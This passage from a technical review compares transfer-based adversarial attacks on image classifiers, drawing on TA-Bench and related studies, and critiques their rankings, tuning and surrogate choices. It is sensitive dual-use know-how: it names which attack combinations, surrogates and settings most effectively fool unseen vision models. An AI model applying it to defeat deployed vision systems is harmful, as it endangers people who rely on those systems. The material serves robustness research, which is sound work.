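| Original ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 100.0% | 14.8 |
| SGM | 90.3% | 100.0% | 14.8 |
| DSM | 95.7% | 97.6% | 15.9 |
| LinBP | 98.1% | 100.0% | 14.8 |
| RFA (very small training perturbations) | 99.1% | 96.4% | 16.0 |
| IAA | 99.5% | 34.9% | 22.4 |

The original network has 100% accuracy because Zhao and colleagues chose images that it classifies correctly. IAA's surrogate misclassifies about two thirds of these images but still produces the most transferable perturbations. It is also the least similar to the victim, which counts against the intuition that a good surrogate must resemble its victim.

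Zhao and colleagues describe a "clear negative correlation" between success and the other properties of the surrogate, but their table supports a weaker claim. Success varies by about 20 points across all the surrogates, and by 18.5 points among the three with 100% accuracy. From RFA to IAA, accuracy falls by more than 60 points while success rises by 0.4. They also measured interpretability by how well a surrogate recognizes an image from only the regions it treats as important. DSM scores better than the original network on both of their measures and also transfers better. Low accuracy evidently doesn't prevent transfer, but these results don't show that it helps.

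SGM's result is uncertain. Its success rate on DenseNet-121 is 79.1% in the main ranking, no better than the baseline, but 90.3% in the table of surrogate properties. For that table, Zhao and colleagues changed the forward pass of SGM and LinBP as well as the backward pass. That might explain the difference, but LinBP has the same 98.1% in both places. The 79.1% looks suspiciously low, because SGM beats the baseline on DenseNet-121 by 16 points at the smaller budget of 8/255. With either figure, SGM has the lowest average in its family.

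### What generative attacks learn from

The generative attacks differ mainly in the loss used to train the generator. GAP uses the cross-entropy loss on the fixed classifier's output. CDA keeps GAP's general approach but rewards a large difference between the classifier's outputs for the clean and adversarial images. GAPF and BIA maximize the difference between the two images' intermediate features. TTP, a targeted attack, trains a separate generator for each target class and tries to make the classifier respond to the adversarial images as it does to real images of that class.

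Zhao and colleagues conclude that the feature losses of GAPF and BIA outperform the output losses of GAP and CDA, which is true in their results at 8/255, where CDA weakens sharply, but not at 16/255. At 16/255, CDA beats BIA on all four undefended victims and has the highest average of any attack, 94.6%. GAPF averages 92.7% because it is slightly better than CDA on the three convolutional networks but worse on the vision transformer (72.5% against 82.1%).

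The comparison between GAP and CDA is better evidence of the effect of a loss, because the two attacks are otherwise similar and were both trained against a ResNet-152. CDA's average is 27 points higher than GAP's, so a better output loss can bring a large gain without using intermediate features.

The perturbation limit used in training also has a large effect. A generator can train with one limit and then produce perturbations with another, because clipping enforces the final limit. Zhao and colleagues trained GAP with limits from 4/255 to 32/255. With the final limit fixed at 16/255, the choice of training limit changed the success rate by about 25 points, almost as much as the gap between GAP and CDA. Training limits between 8/255 and 16/255 worked best for every final limit, so the usual value of 10/255 is a reasonable default. One might expect a generator to do best when its training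 limit matches the final one, and Zhao and colleagues have no explanation for why this isn't always so.

### The best and worst of each family

The main ranking includes the best settings from these tests. The table gives the attacks with the highest and lowest average in each family on undefended victims, at a budget of 16/255.

| Family | Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer | Mean |
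|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 54.3% |
| Gradient stabilization | Best: pre-gradient PI | 92.1% | 87.7% | 66.0% | 33.3% | 69.8% |
| | Worst: MI | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% | 62.8% |
| Input augmentation | Best: DI | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| | Worst: Admix | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% | 62.5% |
| Feature-level | Best: FIA | 97.5% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 61.8% | 86.2% |
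| | Worst: AA | 61.8% | 64.1% | 43.5% | 26.1% | 48.9% |
| Surrogate modification | Best: RFA (very small training perturbations) | 99.1% | 96.7% | 89.2% | 63.1% | 87.0% |
| | Worst: SGM | 79.1% | 83.0% | 55.4% | 31.8% | 62.3% |
| Generative | Best: CDA | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 82.1% | 94.6% |
| | Worst: GAP | 82.1% | 87.4% | 65.1% | 34.8% | 67.4% |

The families overlap a great deal. Pre-gradient PI, the best attack in the weakest family, beats the worst attack in each of the other families with only ten steps. The best attacks differ little on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, where all but pre-gradient PI succeed at least 96% of the time. They differ more on Inception-v3 and the vision transformer.

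Zhao and colleagues conclude that generative attacks and some surrogate modifications, which require a new model, outperform attacks on off-the-shelf surrogates in almost all cases. FIA is a considerable exception. It uses an ordinary ResNet-50, yet its average is higher than those of IAA, LinBP, BIA and GAP. The generative attacks also trained on extra images, and all except TTP learned from a ResNet-152 instead of the ResNet-50 used as the surrogate elsewhere. Their lead therefore can't be credited to the generative approach alone.

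### Tuning the baseline

An attack that runs to convergence can still have a poor step size or momentum factor. Zhang and colleagues varied these settings for seven attacks at a budget of 16/255, using VGG-16 as the surrogate and 10,000 ImageNet images. Their table gives each attack's mean success rate on other convolutional networks and transformers, with the default settings and with the best settings they found.

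| Attack | Default settings | Best settings | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.1% | 51.6% | 15.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 55.6% | 56.7% | 1.1 |
| NI-FGSM | 57.4% | 58.6% | 1.2 |
| PI-FGSM (patch-wise perturbation) | 60.2% | 61.0% | 0.8 |
| GIMI-FGSM (momentum from a preliminary run) | 60.7% | 61.7% | 1.0 |
| EMI-FGSM (averages gradients along the momentum direction) | 65.0% | 67.1% | 2.1 |
| VT | 69.5% | 73.8% | 4.3 |

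I-FGSM, the main baseline for new methods, gains by far the most from tuning. MI-FGSM leads it by 19.5 points with default settings but by only 5.1 when both use their best settings. About three quarters of momentum's apparent advantage therefore comes from running the baseline with poor settings. However, tuning widens VT's lead over MI-FGSM from 13.9 to 17.1 points, although VT also uses many more gradients.

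Zhang and colleagues found that I-FGSM gets worse as the number of steps rises from 1 to 20, which seems to contradict the view that attacks without momentum need more steps. The likely explanation is their step size, which follows the convention α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps. A two-step attack moves each pixel value by 8 at a time and a 20-step attack by 0.8, so a pixel can travel a total distance of 16 in either case. TA-Bench uses a fixed step size of 1.6, which allows a total distance of 80 over 50 steps and leaves room to rearrange the perturbation. Results with a shrinking step therefore mostly measure the value of large early steps, while results with a fixed step measure the effect of running the attack longer.

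The best number of steps also varies widely between attacks. For a test on Google's image-recognition service, Zhang and colleagues used two steps for I-FGSM, five for MI-FGSM, 18 for patch-wise PI-FGSM and 32 for VT. A larger step size helped several momentum attacks but hurt patch-wise PI-FGSM. A momentum factor of 1.0 or 1.2 was generally best, so the usual value of 1.0 needs little change.

One of several improvements the same paper proposes is to replace the constant step size with a schedule that starts large and shrinks. In its table, a logarithmic schedule raises VT from 69.5% to 73.9%, which the paper presents as a significant gain. But once VT's other settings are tuned, it reaches 73.8% with a constant step and 74.1% with the schedule, so the gain from the schedule falls from 4.4 points to 0.3.

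Another proposal, which starts the momentum sum with gradients from several random points around the clean image, keeps more of its gain. It adds 8.8 points to MI-FGSM with default settings and 8.1 points with the best settings. The extra gradients increase computation by around 50%, so a baseline with equal computation is still needed to measure how much of the gain comes from the random points.

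Zhang and colleagues tested five attacks on Google's service, using 100 adversarial images for each. The average success rate was 23.6% with default settings. Adjusting the settings added 11.6 percentage points, and the paper's new techniques added another 10.8. Tuning therefore contributed about as much as the new techniques, and the difference between the two gains means little with so few images.

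The number of gradients averaged in each step also affects whether an attack has converged. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) varied this number for VT and three newer attacks that sample points around the image. All four improved a lot up to about 15 samples per step, and the three newer ones improved further beyond that. A test with five samples would therefore understate all of them, and one that stops at 15 would favour VT. For DI, Zhang and colleagues found that extra copies made little difference with VGG-16 as the surrogate, whereas 20 copies raised its success by 11 points in the equal-copy test with Inception-v3.

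## Tests that add each method to a strong combined attack

TA-Bench also tests whether a method still helps when the attack already uses image augmentations and momentum. Li and colleagues searched for the strongest combination of the two, then added other methods to it one at a time. Several methods that had clearly improved I-FGSM added nothing to the combination or weakened it, while a few that had seemed useless with I-FGSM became very effective.

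The percentages below are victim accuracies unless the text says otherwise, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The budget is 8/255.

### Finding the combined optimizer

The search included DI, TI, SI and Admix, plus the uniform noise from VT and TAIG and the patch dropping from IR. Patch dropping divided the perturbation into 16 × 16 patches and randomly removed half of them in every step. The momentum options were MI, NI, pre-gradient PI and none. The attack could start from the clean image or from a random point near it. Because Admix already includes SI, these options allow 384 combinations. Li and colleagues tested the combinations on each of their ten surrogates, using the other nine models as victims.

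The best combination used noise, patch dropping, resizing (DI), shifting (TI) and pre-gradient PI. It lowered the victim models' mean accuracy to 42.42%, compared with 91.58% for I-FGSM, so the success rate rose from about 8% to 58%. Momentum alone lowered accuracy only to 87.64%.

The type of momentum made almost no difference. With the same four augmentations, accuracy was 42.42% under pre-gradient PI, 42.45% under NI and 42.46% under MI. The three were also nearly tied without augmentation, so combining methods doesn't explain why pre-gradient PI lost the seven-point lead it had over MI in the ranking by Zhao and colleagues. That ranking used ten steps and twice the budget. The 100 small steps used here may give all three enough time to reach equally good images.

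Adding SI or Admix weakened the combination, raising mean accuracy to 43.12% with SI (43.28% in the appendix) and 44.11% with Admix. Li and colleagues suggest that scaling or mixing on top of patch dropping distorts the image too much for the surrogate to process normally. They used default settings for every component, so a milder version of SI might still help.

The average also combines very different results across surrogates. SI weakened the attack by 7 points on ResNet-50 but strengthened it by 9 points on EfficientNetV2-M, a newer convolutional network. The chosen optimizer is therefore a weak baseline for EfficientNetV2-M, so a method tested there can look better than it should.

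Li and colleagues seem to have selected the winning combination on the same 5,000 images they used for the main tests, since its figures and those for I-FGSM are identical in both tables for all ten surrogates. This could slightly favour the combined optimizer, because the best score among several hundred combinations is partly due to luck. The effect should be small, as the ten best combinations are within one point of each other.

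A bigger limitation is that every combination used only one transformed copy per step. An attacker who averages 20 copies would probably start from a stronger attack, and TA-Bench doesn't measure how much the other methods would add to it.

### Feature-level attacks lose their advantage

The table shows results for four feature-level methods, averaged over the ten surrogates. ILA++ is a later version of ILA. The last column shows results on 15 other victim models, which were not used to choose the settings.

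| Method | With I-FGSM | With the combined optimizer | With the combined optimizer, 15 further victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58% | 42.42% | 52.65% |
| TAP | 91.25% | 51.54% | 62.13% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% | 62.92% |
| ILA++ | 79.85% | 41.50% | 52.96% |
| NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% | 53.48% |

NAA improves I-FGSM by 19 points, the most of any method that works on all ten surrogates, but it doesn't improve the combined optimizer. The apparent loss of 0.18 points is too small to be meaningful, because Li and colleagues' results for the same attacks under the same conditions differ by 0.15 to 0.3 points between two appendix tables. ILA++ still adds about one point on the original victims, but this gain disappears on the 15 others.

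FIA goes from an 11.5-point gain to an 11.7-point loss, so an attacker who already has the combined optimizer would do much better without it. Yet Zhao and colleagues ranked FIA as the best attack on an unmodified surrogate.

Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results for FIA, NAA and ILA++. Li and colleagues chose the layer for each method on 500 separate images, and repeated the choice for every surrogate and both optimizers. They made the choice using the eventual victim models, which should have helped these methods. TAP instead ran with the settings from its original paper, so its nine-point loss is weaker evidence against it.

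The layers that worked best may explain why the gains disappeared. On ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks, FIA worked best on the second block with I-FGSM but on the twelfth with the combined optimizer. On ResNet-50, the best layer for FIA, NAA and ILA++ moved from the second stage to the fourth and last, which Zhao and colleagues had found to be a poor choice. Augmentation may already make the attack less specific to one network, so attacking the middle layers would only lose information about the class. A feature-level attack on the last layer is close to an ordinary attack on the output, so little of the original idea remains to produce a gain.

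This doesn't explain why FIA does worse than using no feature-level method. One possible cause is that FIA computes its weights once, on the clean image. After the optimizer resizes and shifts the image, an important feature may no longer be at the position with the large weight. Li and colleagues didn't test this, but an experiment could do so by recomputing the weights for each transformed image.

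### Methods that help more in combination

SGM, which shrinks the gradient through the main path of each block, still helped when added to the combined optimizer. On ResNet-50 it lowered accuracy from 35.70% to 31.97%, a gain of 3.7 points, compared with 15 points when added to I-FGSM. On some other surrogates, SGM gained more with the combined optimizer than with I-FGSM. Its gain rose from 4 points to 21 on Swin-B, a vision transformer, and from 16 to 25 on EfficientNetV2-M, although about 9 of those 25 points would disappear if the baseline there also used SI.

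SE, a method designed for vision transformers, barely helped I-FGSM on the transformer DeiT-B, lowering accuracy from 90.28% to 89.18%. When added to the combined optimizer, it lowered accuracy from 36.58% to 18.61%, the best result in the main table. A researcher who tested SE only on I-FGSM would have had little reason to keep it. But on ViT-B, another transformer, SE made the combined attack three points weaker.

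LinBP's effect changed in a similar way on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. It slightly weakened I-FGSM but lowered accuracy from 33.64% to 18.81% with the combined optimizer. On EfficientNetV2-M, it made the combined attack much weaker, raising accuracy from 52.98% to 90.10%.

Some gains may grow with a stronger attack partly because I-FGSM leaves most images far from being misclassified. A method can improve the direction of every perturbation without pushing many images across the decision boundary. A stronger attack brings more images close to the boundary, so the same improvement changes more labels. Testing on I-FGSM can therefore overstate or understate a method's gain, and readers can't correct published gains by subtracting a constant.

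### How DRA, LGV and MoreBayesian retrain the surrogate

Besides RFA, TA-Bench includes three methods that retrain a ResNet-50.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, introduced the distribution-relevant attack (DRA), which builds on the idea that all classifiers perform poorly on images unlike their training data. A perturbation that makes a picture of a frog unlike real pictures of frogs should then fool many networks. To find such a perturbation, the attacker would need the gradient of log p(x|y), where p(x|y) is the true density of images x in class y. Nobody knows this density, so DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradient approximates the true one.

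The fine-tuning minimizes the expected squared distance between the two gradients. Integration by parts removes the unknown density and, apart from a constant, leaves

E[ ‖∇ₓ log q(y|x)‖² + 2 · tr(∇ₓ² log q(y|x)) ],

where q(y|x) is the probability that the surrogate gives to the true class. The trace, tr, is the sum of the second derivatives, one for each pixel value.

A one-pixel example shows why this works. Suppose the pixel's value in one class is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4, so the true gradient is −x/4. If the surrogate's gradient is −ax, the first term is 4a² and the second is −2a. Their sum is smallest at a = 1/4, where the surrogate's gradient equals the true one. The training needs only example images, not the formula for the density.

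For real images, Zhu and colleagues estimate the trace with one random vector per image, because computing it exactly would take a number of backward passes proportional to the number of pixel values. They multiply the new loss by 6, add it to the classification loss and train for 20 epochs. For ResNet-50, each epoch takes 8 hours on one graphics processor, so the full training takes 160 hours.

With a ResNet-50 surrogate and perturbations of up to 16/255, DRA fooled VGG-19 on 98.3% of images, compared with 53.0% for plain PGD, and a vision transformer on 58.5%, compared with 3.8%. The main comparison also tested DI, MI, ILA, SGM and IR, but only individually, so it didn't show whether DRA would help an attacker who combined several of them.

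LGV (large geometric vicinity) continues training a finished network at a high, constant learning rate and saves copies of the weights along the way, all of which the attack uses. *LGV* (2022) reports that this high learning rate makes the collection less accurate on ordinary images, but that the attack transfers better.

MoreBayesian also attacks many versions of one network, but draws them from a probability distribution over the weights. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, reason that an unknown victim is like another draw from the possible networks for the same task, so an attack that works on many draws should have a better chance of working on the victim.

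The simplest version adds random normal noise to every weight of a trained network, without retraining it, and draws new noise at each step of the attack. Many of these altered networks are worse classifiers, so the full method first fine-tunes the surrogate for ten epochs. The fine-tuning approximately minimizes the loss after the weights have moved a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, which makes networks with slightly different weights more accurate too. The full method also uses SWAG, which averages the weights from different points in the fine-tuning and uses their spread to set how much each weight varies.

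On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a budget of 4/255, I-FGSM had a mean success rate of 43.1%. Adding noise to the weights raised it to 57.4%, fine-tuning to 79.0% and SWAG to 83.4%, so most of the gain came from the first two steps.

On ImageNet, MoreBayesian had an average success rate of 91.33%, compared with 72.28% for LGV and 27.69% for I-FGSM. All ten victim models were convolutional networks, and the main comparison did not include RFA or DRA.

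### Retrained surrogates with the combined optimizer

The next table gives the results for a ResNet-50 surrogate. The first row uses the ordinary network. SGM, FIA and NAA change only the attack on that network, while the last four methods retrain it.

| Method | With I-FGSM | With the combined optimizer | With the combined optimizer, 15 further victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.79% | 35.70% | 52.38% |
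| SGM | 72.56% | 31.97% | 49.87% |
| FIA | 68.48% | 38.22% | 53.63% |
| NAA | 70.34% | 38.04% | 53.93% |
| RFA | 47.49% | 43.00% | 62.08% |
| DRA | 48.55% | 51.10% | 68.80% |
| LGV | 74.84% | 31.82% | 50.79% |
| MoreBayesian | 63.40% | 27.09% | 47.13% |

RFA and DRA perform far better than the other methods with I-FGSM, but they make the combined optimizer worse, by 7 and 15 points respectively. LGV and MoreBayesian look weaker with I-FGSM but improve the combined optimizer by about 4 and 9 points. A paper that tested only with the combined optimizer instead of only with I-FGSM would therefore recommend MoreBayesian rather than RFA.

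The ordinary ResNet-50 with the combined optimizer also beats all four retrained networks with I-FGSM. An attacker who could either retrain the network or improve the optimizer, but not both, should improve the optimizer, which requires no training. DRA's retrained network works slightly better with plain I-FGSM than with the combined optimizer, so doing both isn't useful in that case.

RFA and DRA may overlap with augmentation more than LGV and MoreBayesian do. Both change the surrogate so that its gradients depend less on fine details that other networks ignore, and averaging over transformed images has a similar effect. LGV and MoreBayesian vary the network itself, which no transformation of the image can do. This would explain why only LGV and MoreBayesian still help, but not why RFA and DRA make the attack worse.

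The settings may also have disadvantaged DRA. Li and colleagues used the retrained networks that each method's developers had released, and Zhu and colleagues had mainly tested theirs with ten steps at twice TA-Bench's budget. Retraining with less weight on the new loss might produce a network that works better with augmentation. The results are good evidence against adding the released DRA network to this optimizer at 8/255, but weaker evidence against the idea behind DRA.

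MoreBayesian's win needs independent confirmation because the same four researchers created both the method and the benchmark. They had developed MoreBayesian with a ResNet-50 surrogate and the same budget and step size that TA-Bench uses, so the benchmark's conditions suited it. It also ranks first only with the optimizer they assembled.

Several facts count in the result's favor. Li and colleagues chose the optimizer by its performance on ten ordinary networks rather than retrained ones. They also published the I-FGSM comparison, in which MoreBayesian trails RFA by 16 points. They used one network per step for both MoreBayesian and LGV, its closest competitor, so MoreBayesian didn't win by computing more gradients. Its lead over LGV is 4.7 points on the original victims and 3.7 on the 15 others. That is much less than the 19 points in the MoreBayesian paper, but too large to be explained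 by the run-to-run variation seen elsewhere in the benchmark.

### Generative attacks against the same optimizer

Li and colleagues ran the combined optimizer on the same ResNet-152 used to train the generative attacks. This removed a difference in source models that had complicated the ranking by Zhao and colleagues.

| Attack | Mean victim accuracy |
|---|---|
| Combined optimizer | 31.14% |
| GAPF | 52.91% |
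| BIA | 68.24% |
| CDA | 69.96% |
| TTP | 77.92% |
| C-GSP | 80.21% |

The optimizer beats GAPF, the best generative attack, by 22 points. Almost all of the difference comes from newer types of victim model. On VGG-19, GAPF is slightly better, leaving 6.20% accuracy against the optimizer's 7.14%, and on ResNet-50 it is only four points behind. On ViT-B, GAPF leaves 85.76% accuracy and the optimizer leaves 49.48%. If the comparison had included only older convolutional networks, the two attacks would have looked similarly strong.

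TTP and C-GSP were likely to do badly here because they were designed for targeted attacks. The BIA paper proposed two optional additions for certain circumstances, but both made BIA weaker in this test, raising accuracy to 71.65% and 72.69%.

The lower budget probably explains part of the change from the earlier ranking, since CDA had already weakened sharply at 8/255 in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The rest may come from the stronger combined attack, because Zhao and colleagues compared generative attacks with methods that each used one core technique. Generators are still faster, since they need a single pass per image while the optimizer needs 100 gradient computations. An attacker with millions of images might accept a lower success rate for that speed. The optimizer's augmentations can't be added directly to the generator's single pass, but an attacker could try similar transformations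 while training the generator.

### New victims and a different limit on the perturbation

Li and colleagues had used the same ten models to choose settings and measure success, so some gains could have been specific to those models. Tests on the 15 further victim models, seven convolutional networks and eight vision transformers, check for this. Many of the 15 are larger than the original ten.

The main reversals held, with FIA, RFA and DRA again making the combined optimizer worse and NAA again failing to help. The surviving gains on ResNet-50 shrank, LGV's from 3.9 points to 1.6 and MoreBayesian's from 8.6 to 5.3. Overfitted settings can't easily explain the drop, because Li and colleagues downloaded both retrained networks instead of tuning them on the original victims. More likely, the new victims are harder to fool from a ResNet-50, since the ordinary surrogate's accuracy figure rose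 from 35.70% to 52.38%.

SGM was the most dependable addition. It improved the combined optimizer on all eight surrogates that have the shortcut connections it requires. The gains averaged 8 points and ranged from about 2 on ViT-B to 17 on Swin-B.

In another appendix test, Li and colleagues limited the Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation to 5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker who spread the change evenly over a 224×224-pixel image could alter every value by about 3.3/255. The attacker could also concentrate the change in a few places, which the usual limit forbids.

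The victims' mean accuracy was 55.46% under the combined optimizer, against 92.61% under I-FGSM. Adding FIA raised accuracy to 64.12%. Adding ILA++ raised it to 60.64%, so ILA++ clearly weakened the attack here, although it had slightly strengthened the attack on the original victims. RFA again weakened the attack on ResNet-50, where accuracy rose from 43.09% to 57.76%. MoreBayesian was still the best retrained surrogate with the optimizer, while DRA was the best with I-FGSM.

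SGM again helped on all eight surrogates, by 13 points on average. On DeiT-B, SE again slightly weakened I-FGSM but strengthened the combined optimizer, lowering accuracy from 51.06% to 32.28%. Momentum contributed very little under this limit. The four augmentations without momentum left an accuracy of 56.09%, and the best form of momentum lowered that by only half a point.

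## Tests that change the surrogate and victim architectures

Most of the rankings so far come from one surrogate, usually a ResNet-50, or from an average over several. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture also needs to find out whether the same methods lead on other networks. Yu and colleagues varied both the surrogate and the victim, and Li and colleagues published separate results for each of their ten surrogates. Some methods kept their rank, but many pairs of methods swapped order, and one method was among the best with one surrogate and nearly useless with another.

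### Eighteen victims of four types

Yu and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks, seven vision transformers, four spiking networks and three dynamic networks. A convolution covers only a small neighbourhood of pixels, whereas a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. A neuron in a spiking network sends a signal only when its accumulated input reaches a threshold. The dynamic networks first classify a shrunken version of the image and, if their confidence is too low, examine selected regions at full resolution.

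The table averages the fooling rates that Yu and colleagues report for attacks from a ResNet-50, leaving out the ResNet-50 itself as a victim.

| Attack | Convolutional (3) | Transformer (7) | Spiking (4) | Dynamic (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34.0% | 3.4% | 45.4% | 8.4% |
| TI | 28.8% | 4.6% | 48.1% | 26.0% |
| DI | 68.4% | 9.5% | 66.5% | 23.5% |
| MI | 52.2% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 20.1% |
| IR | 59.3% | 9.9% | 60.2% | 16.5% |
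| SGM | 70.8% | 16.3% | 68.7% | 23.6% |
| LinBP | 80.0% | 11.4% | 82.9% | 23.3% |

LinBP beats SGM on every convolutional and spiking victim but loses to it on all seven transformers. IR beats MI on the convolutional networks and transformers but does worse on the other two types of victim. The order of variance tuning and MI is more consistent, with variance tuning slightly below MI on 16 of the 17 victims.

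TI ranks last on the convolutional networks and first on the dynamic ones, but that first place is doubtful. A dynamic network stops processing an image once its confidence reaches a threshold. Yu and colleagues reported results at the threshold where most attacks, but not TI, transfer worst, so a different threshold could easily change the order.

The 18 victims also provide less independent evidence than 18 unrelated models would. The spiking networks are conversions of two convolutional networks, each calibrated in two ways, so an attack that happens to suit spiking networks gains on four victims at once. The dynamic networks are built from ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 parts.

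### How three scores can rank attacks differently

Yu and colleagues propose three ways to summarize an attack's results on all 18 networks. The ensemble score is the share of images that fool a model that averages the 18 networks' outputs. The count is the average number of networks an image fools. The strictest score is the share of images that fool all 18.

The ensemble score and the count can disagree, as in this made-up case with three victims and two classes. Each number is the probability that a victim assigns to the true class, so a victim is fooled when its number is below 0.5.

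| Attack | Victim 1 | Victim 2 | Victim 3 | Victims fooled | Average | Ensemble fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.62 | No |
| B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.42 | Yes |

Attack A narrowly fools two victims and barely affects the third. Attack B fools only one, but that victim's confidence in the wrong class is high enough to outweigh the other two. Attack B therefore ranks higher by ensemble score, even though A fools more victims.

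Yu and colleagues give the example of ILA with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, which has the highest count (5.52 networks) but the third-lowest ensemble score (1.98%) of eight attacks. This reversal is weaker than it looks. The scores printed for variance tuning (3.38%, 0.06 networks and 1.40%) can't be in the right order, because if 1.40% of images fooled all 18 networks, the count would be at least 0.25. If they should read 1.40%, 3.38 networks and 0.06%, ILA moves up to fifth on ensemble score. The best ensemble score from this surrogate would then be only 2.52%, so the attacks differ little. ILA is third from last on both scores with DenseNet-121, the only other surrogate on which Yu and colleagues ran it.

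With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LinBP fools more of the 18 networks on average than SGM (8.29 against 7.74), but SGM has the better ensemble score (21.62% against 13.44%) and more often fools all 18 (1.22% against 0.52%). This fits the results by victim type, where LinBP gains on networks that are already easy to fool and SGM gains on the transformers.

Yu and colleagues describe the ensemble once as averaging logits (the raw class scores) and once as averaging probabilities, so it isn't certain which it averages. With logits, a network with larger raw scores would have more influence on the result.

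TI has a lower ensemble score than plain PGD when the surrogate is ViT-B/16 (6.64% against 7.22%) or DeiT-B/16 (3.92% against 4.54%). Yu and colleagues describe TI as essentially a way of blurring gradients, so they probably ran the weaker, blurred form. DI has the highest value on all three scores with all three transformer surrogates. With ViT-B/16, it fools all 18 networks on only 5.56% of images, but that still contradicts the claim in the study's abstract that no adversarial image transfers to all popular models.

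### Results by surrogate in TA-Bench

The ranking of FIA and NAA, the two attacks that weight features by importance, depends on the surrogate. Figures from here on are again victim accuracies unless the text says otherwise. With I-FGSM, FIA beats NAA from ResNet-50 (68.48% against 70.34%) and from VGG-19 (71.86% against 78.41%). NAA beats FIA from the other eight surrogates, by up to 16 points. The same split appears on the 15 further victims, although FIA's lead from ResNet-50 shrinks to half a point.

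Li and colleagues call NAA the best method of its group on those eight surrogates, but their table shows SGM ahead on EfficientNetV2-M (79.64% against 83.56%). Zhao and colleagues ranked FIA above NAA using a ResNet-50, which agrees with TA-Bench for that surrogate, but their ranking would have been a poor guide for most of the others. New papers still risk reporting rankings that don't hold on other surrogates. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) tests its attack against 12 varied victims, three of them transformers, but its only surrogates are ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the two on which FIA wins.

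LinBP's results vary even more. With ConvNeXt-B as the surrogate, it came within 0.2 points of SE's best result with the combined optimizer. On the 15 further victims, LinBP with this surrogate lowers accuracy from 42.48% to 30.81%, a better result than any other combination of method and surrogate. But LinBP helps with only two of the ten surrogates on those victims, and its average over all ten is 11 points worse than the optimizer alone.

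An average over surrogates would therefore rule LinBP out, although an attacker who can choose the surrogate might well want it. The average is the better guide for an attacker with only one network, while the best single result is useful to an attacker with several, provided that it holds on new victims. LinBP's result from ConvNeXt-B did hold, but SE on DeiT-B fell behind several other attack-surrogate pairs, including SGM on Swin-B (36.42% against 31.88%).

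The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of method. With the combined optimizer alone, accuracy on the 15 further victims ranges from 42.13% for attacks from ViT-B to 69.70% for attacks from Inception-v3. That difference is 28 points, compared with 17 for SGM's largest gain. The VT and Admix papers used Inception-v3, the worst of the ten surrogates here, for the results compared earlier.

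### From convolutional networks to transformers and back

Li and colleagues recommend transformers as surrogates, based partly on a comparison of SGM from ResNet-50 with SGM from ViT-B, both using the combined optimizer. The table gives the mean accuracy of the eight victims tested against both attacks.

| Victims | From ResNet-50 | From ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, Inception-v3 | 5.32% | 32.36% |
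| EfficientNetV2-M, ConvNeXt-B | 28.97% | 35.45% |
| DeiT-B, BEiT-B, Swin-B (transformers) | 44.04% | 22.54% |
| MLP-Mixer-B (neither convolution nor attention) | 38.70% | 25.92% |
| All eight | 29.93% | 28.65% |

Attacks from each surrogate work better on victims with the same type of architecture, but those from ViT-B lose less of their effectiveness on the other type. SGM from ResNet-50 leaves ViT-B with 48.32% accuracy, while SGM from ViT-B leaves ResNet-50 with 30.00%. Yu and colleagues found the same asymmetry with DI, whose fooling rate was 36.66% from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 and 7.12% in the opposite direction.

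Li and colleagues report averages of 31.97% from ResNet-50 and 28.80% from ViT-B, which somewhat overstate the difference. Each average leaves out the surrogate itself, so the ResNet-50 average includes ViT-B, a hard victim, and the ViT-B average includes ResNet-50, an easier one. On the eight shared victims, the gap is only 1.3 points. The 15 further victims support the recommendation better, with 49.87% from ResNet-50 and 39.80% from ViT-B, though eight of them are transformers.

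The advantage also depends on the optimizer. With plain I-FGSM, ViT-B is a worse surrogate than ResNet-50 on the same 15 victims (93.20% against 89.95%).

### SE and PNA, two methods for transformers

Each block of a vision transformer passes on a class token, a list of numbers that gathers information about the whole image. Normally only the last block's token goes to the classifier. SE (self-ensemble) sends the tokens from all blocks through the same classifier and adds their losses, so the perturbation also has to disrupt the earlier blocks. PNA (Pay No Attention) leaves the attention step out of the backward pass, an idea similar to SGM's.

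Yu and colleagues added PNA and SE separately to five basic attacks, using ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, and conclude that both methods improve transfer to all victims. This is nearly true of PNA, which raised the fooling rate in 83 of 85 comparisons. SE raised it in 74, but lowered it with all five attacks on ViT-L/16, a larger transformer, and Swin-B, which has a different design. For instance, adding SE to MI reduced the fooling rate on Swin-B from 18.70% to 12.66%.

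TA-Bench ran both methods from several transformers. The next table shows victim accuracy on the 15 further victims with the combined optimizer.

| Surrogate | Optimizer alone | With SE | With PNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 42.13% | 49.70% | 44.36% |
| DeiT-B | 48.85% | 36.42% | 37.73% |
| BEiT-B | 42.27% | 38.79% | 41.19% |

ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture but were trained differently. SE improves transfer by 12 points with one of them as the surrogate and reduces it by 8 with another. Testing a transformer method on one transformer is therefore not enough, even when the others share its architecture.

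### Methods that run on only some networks

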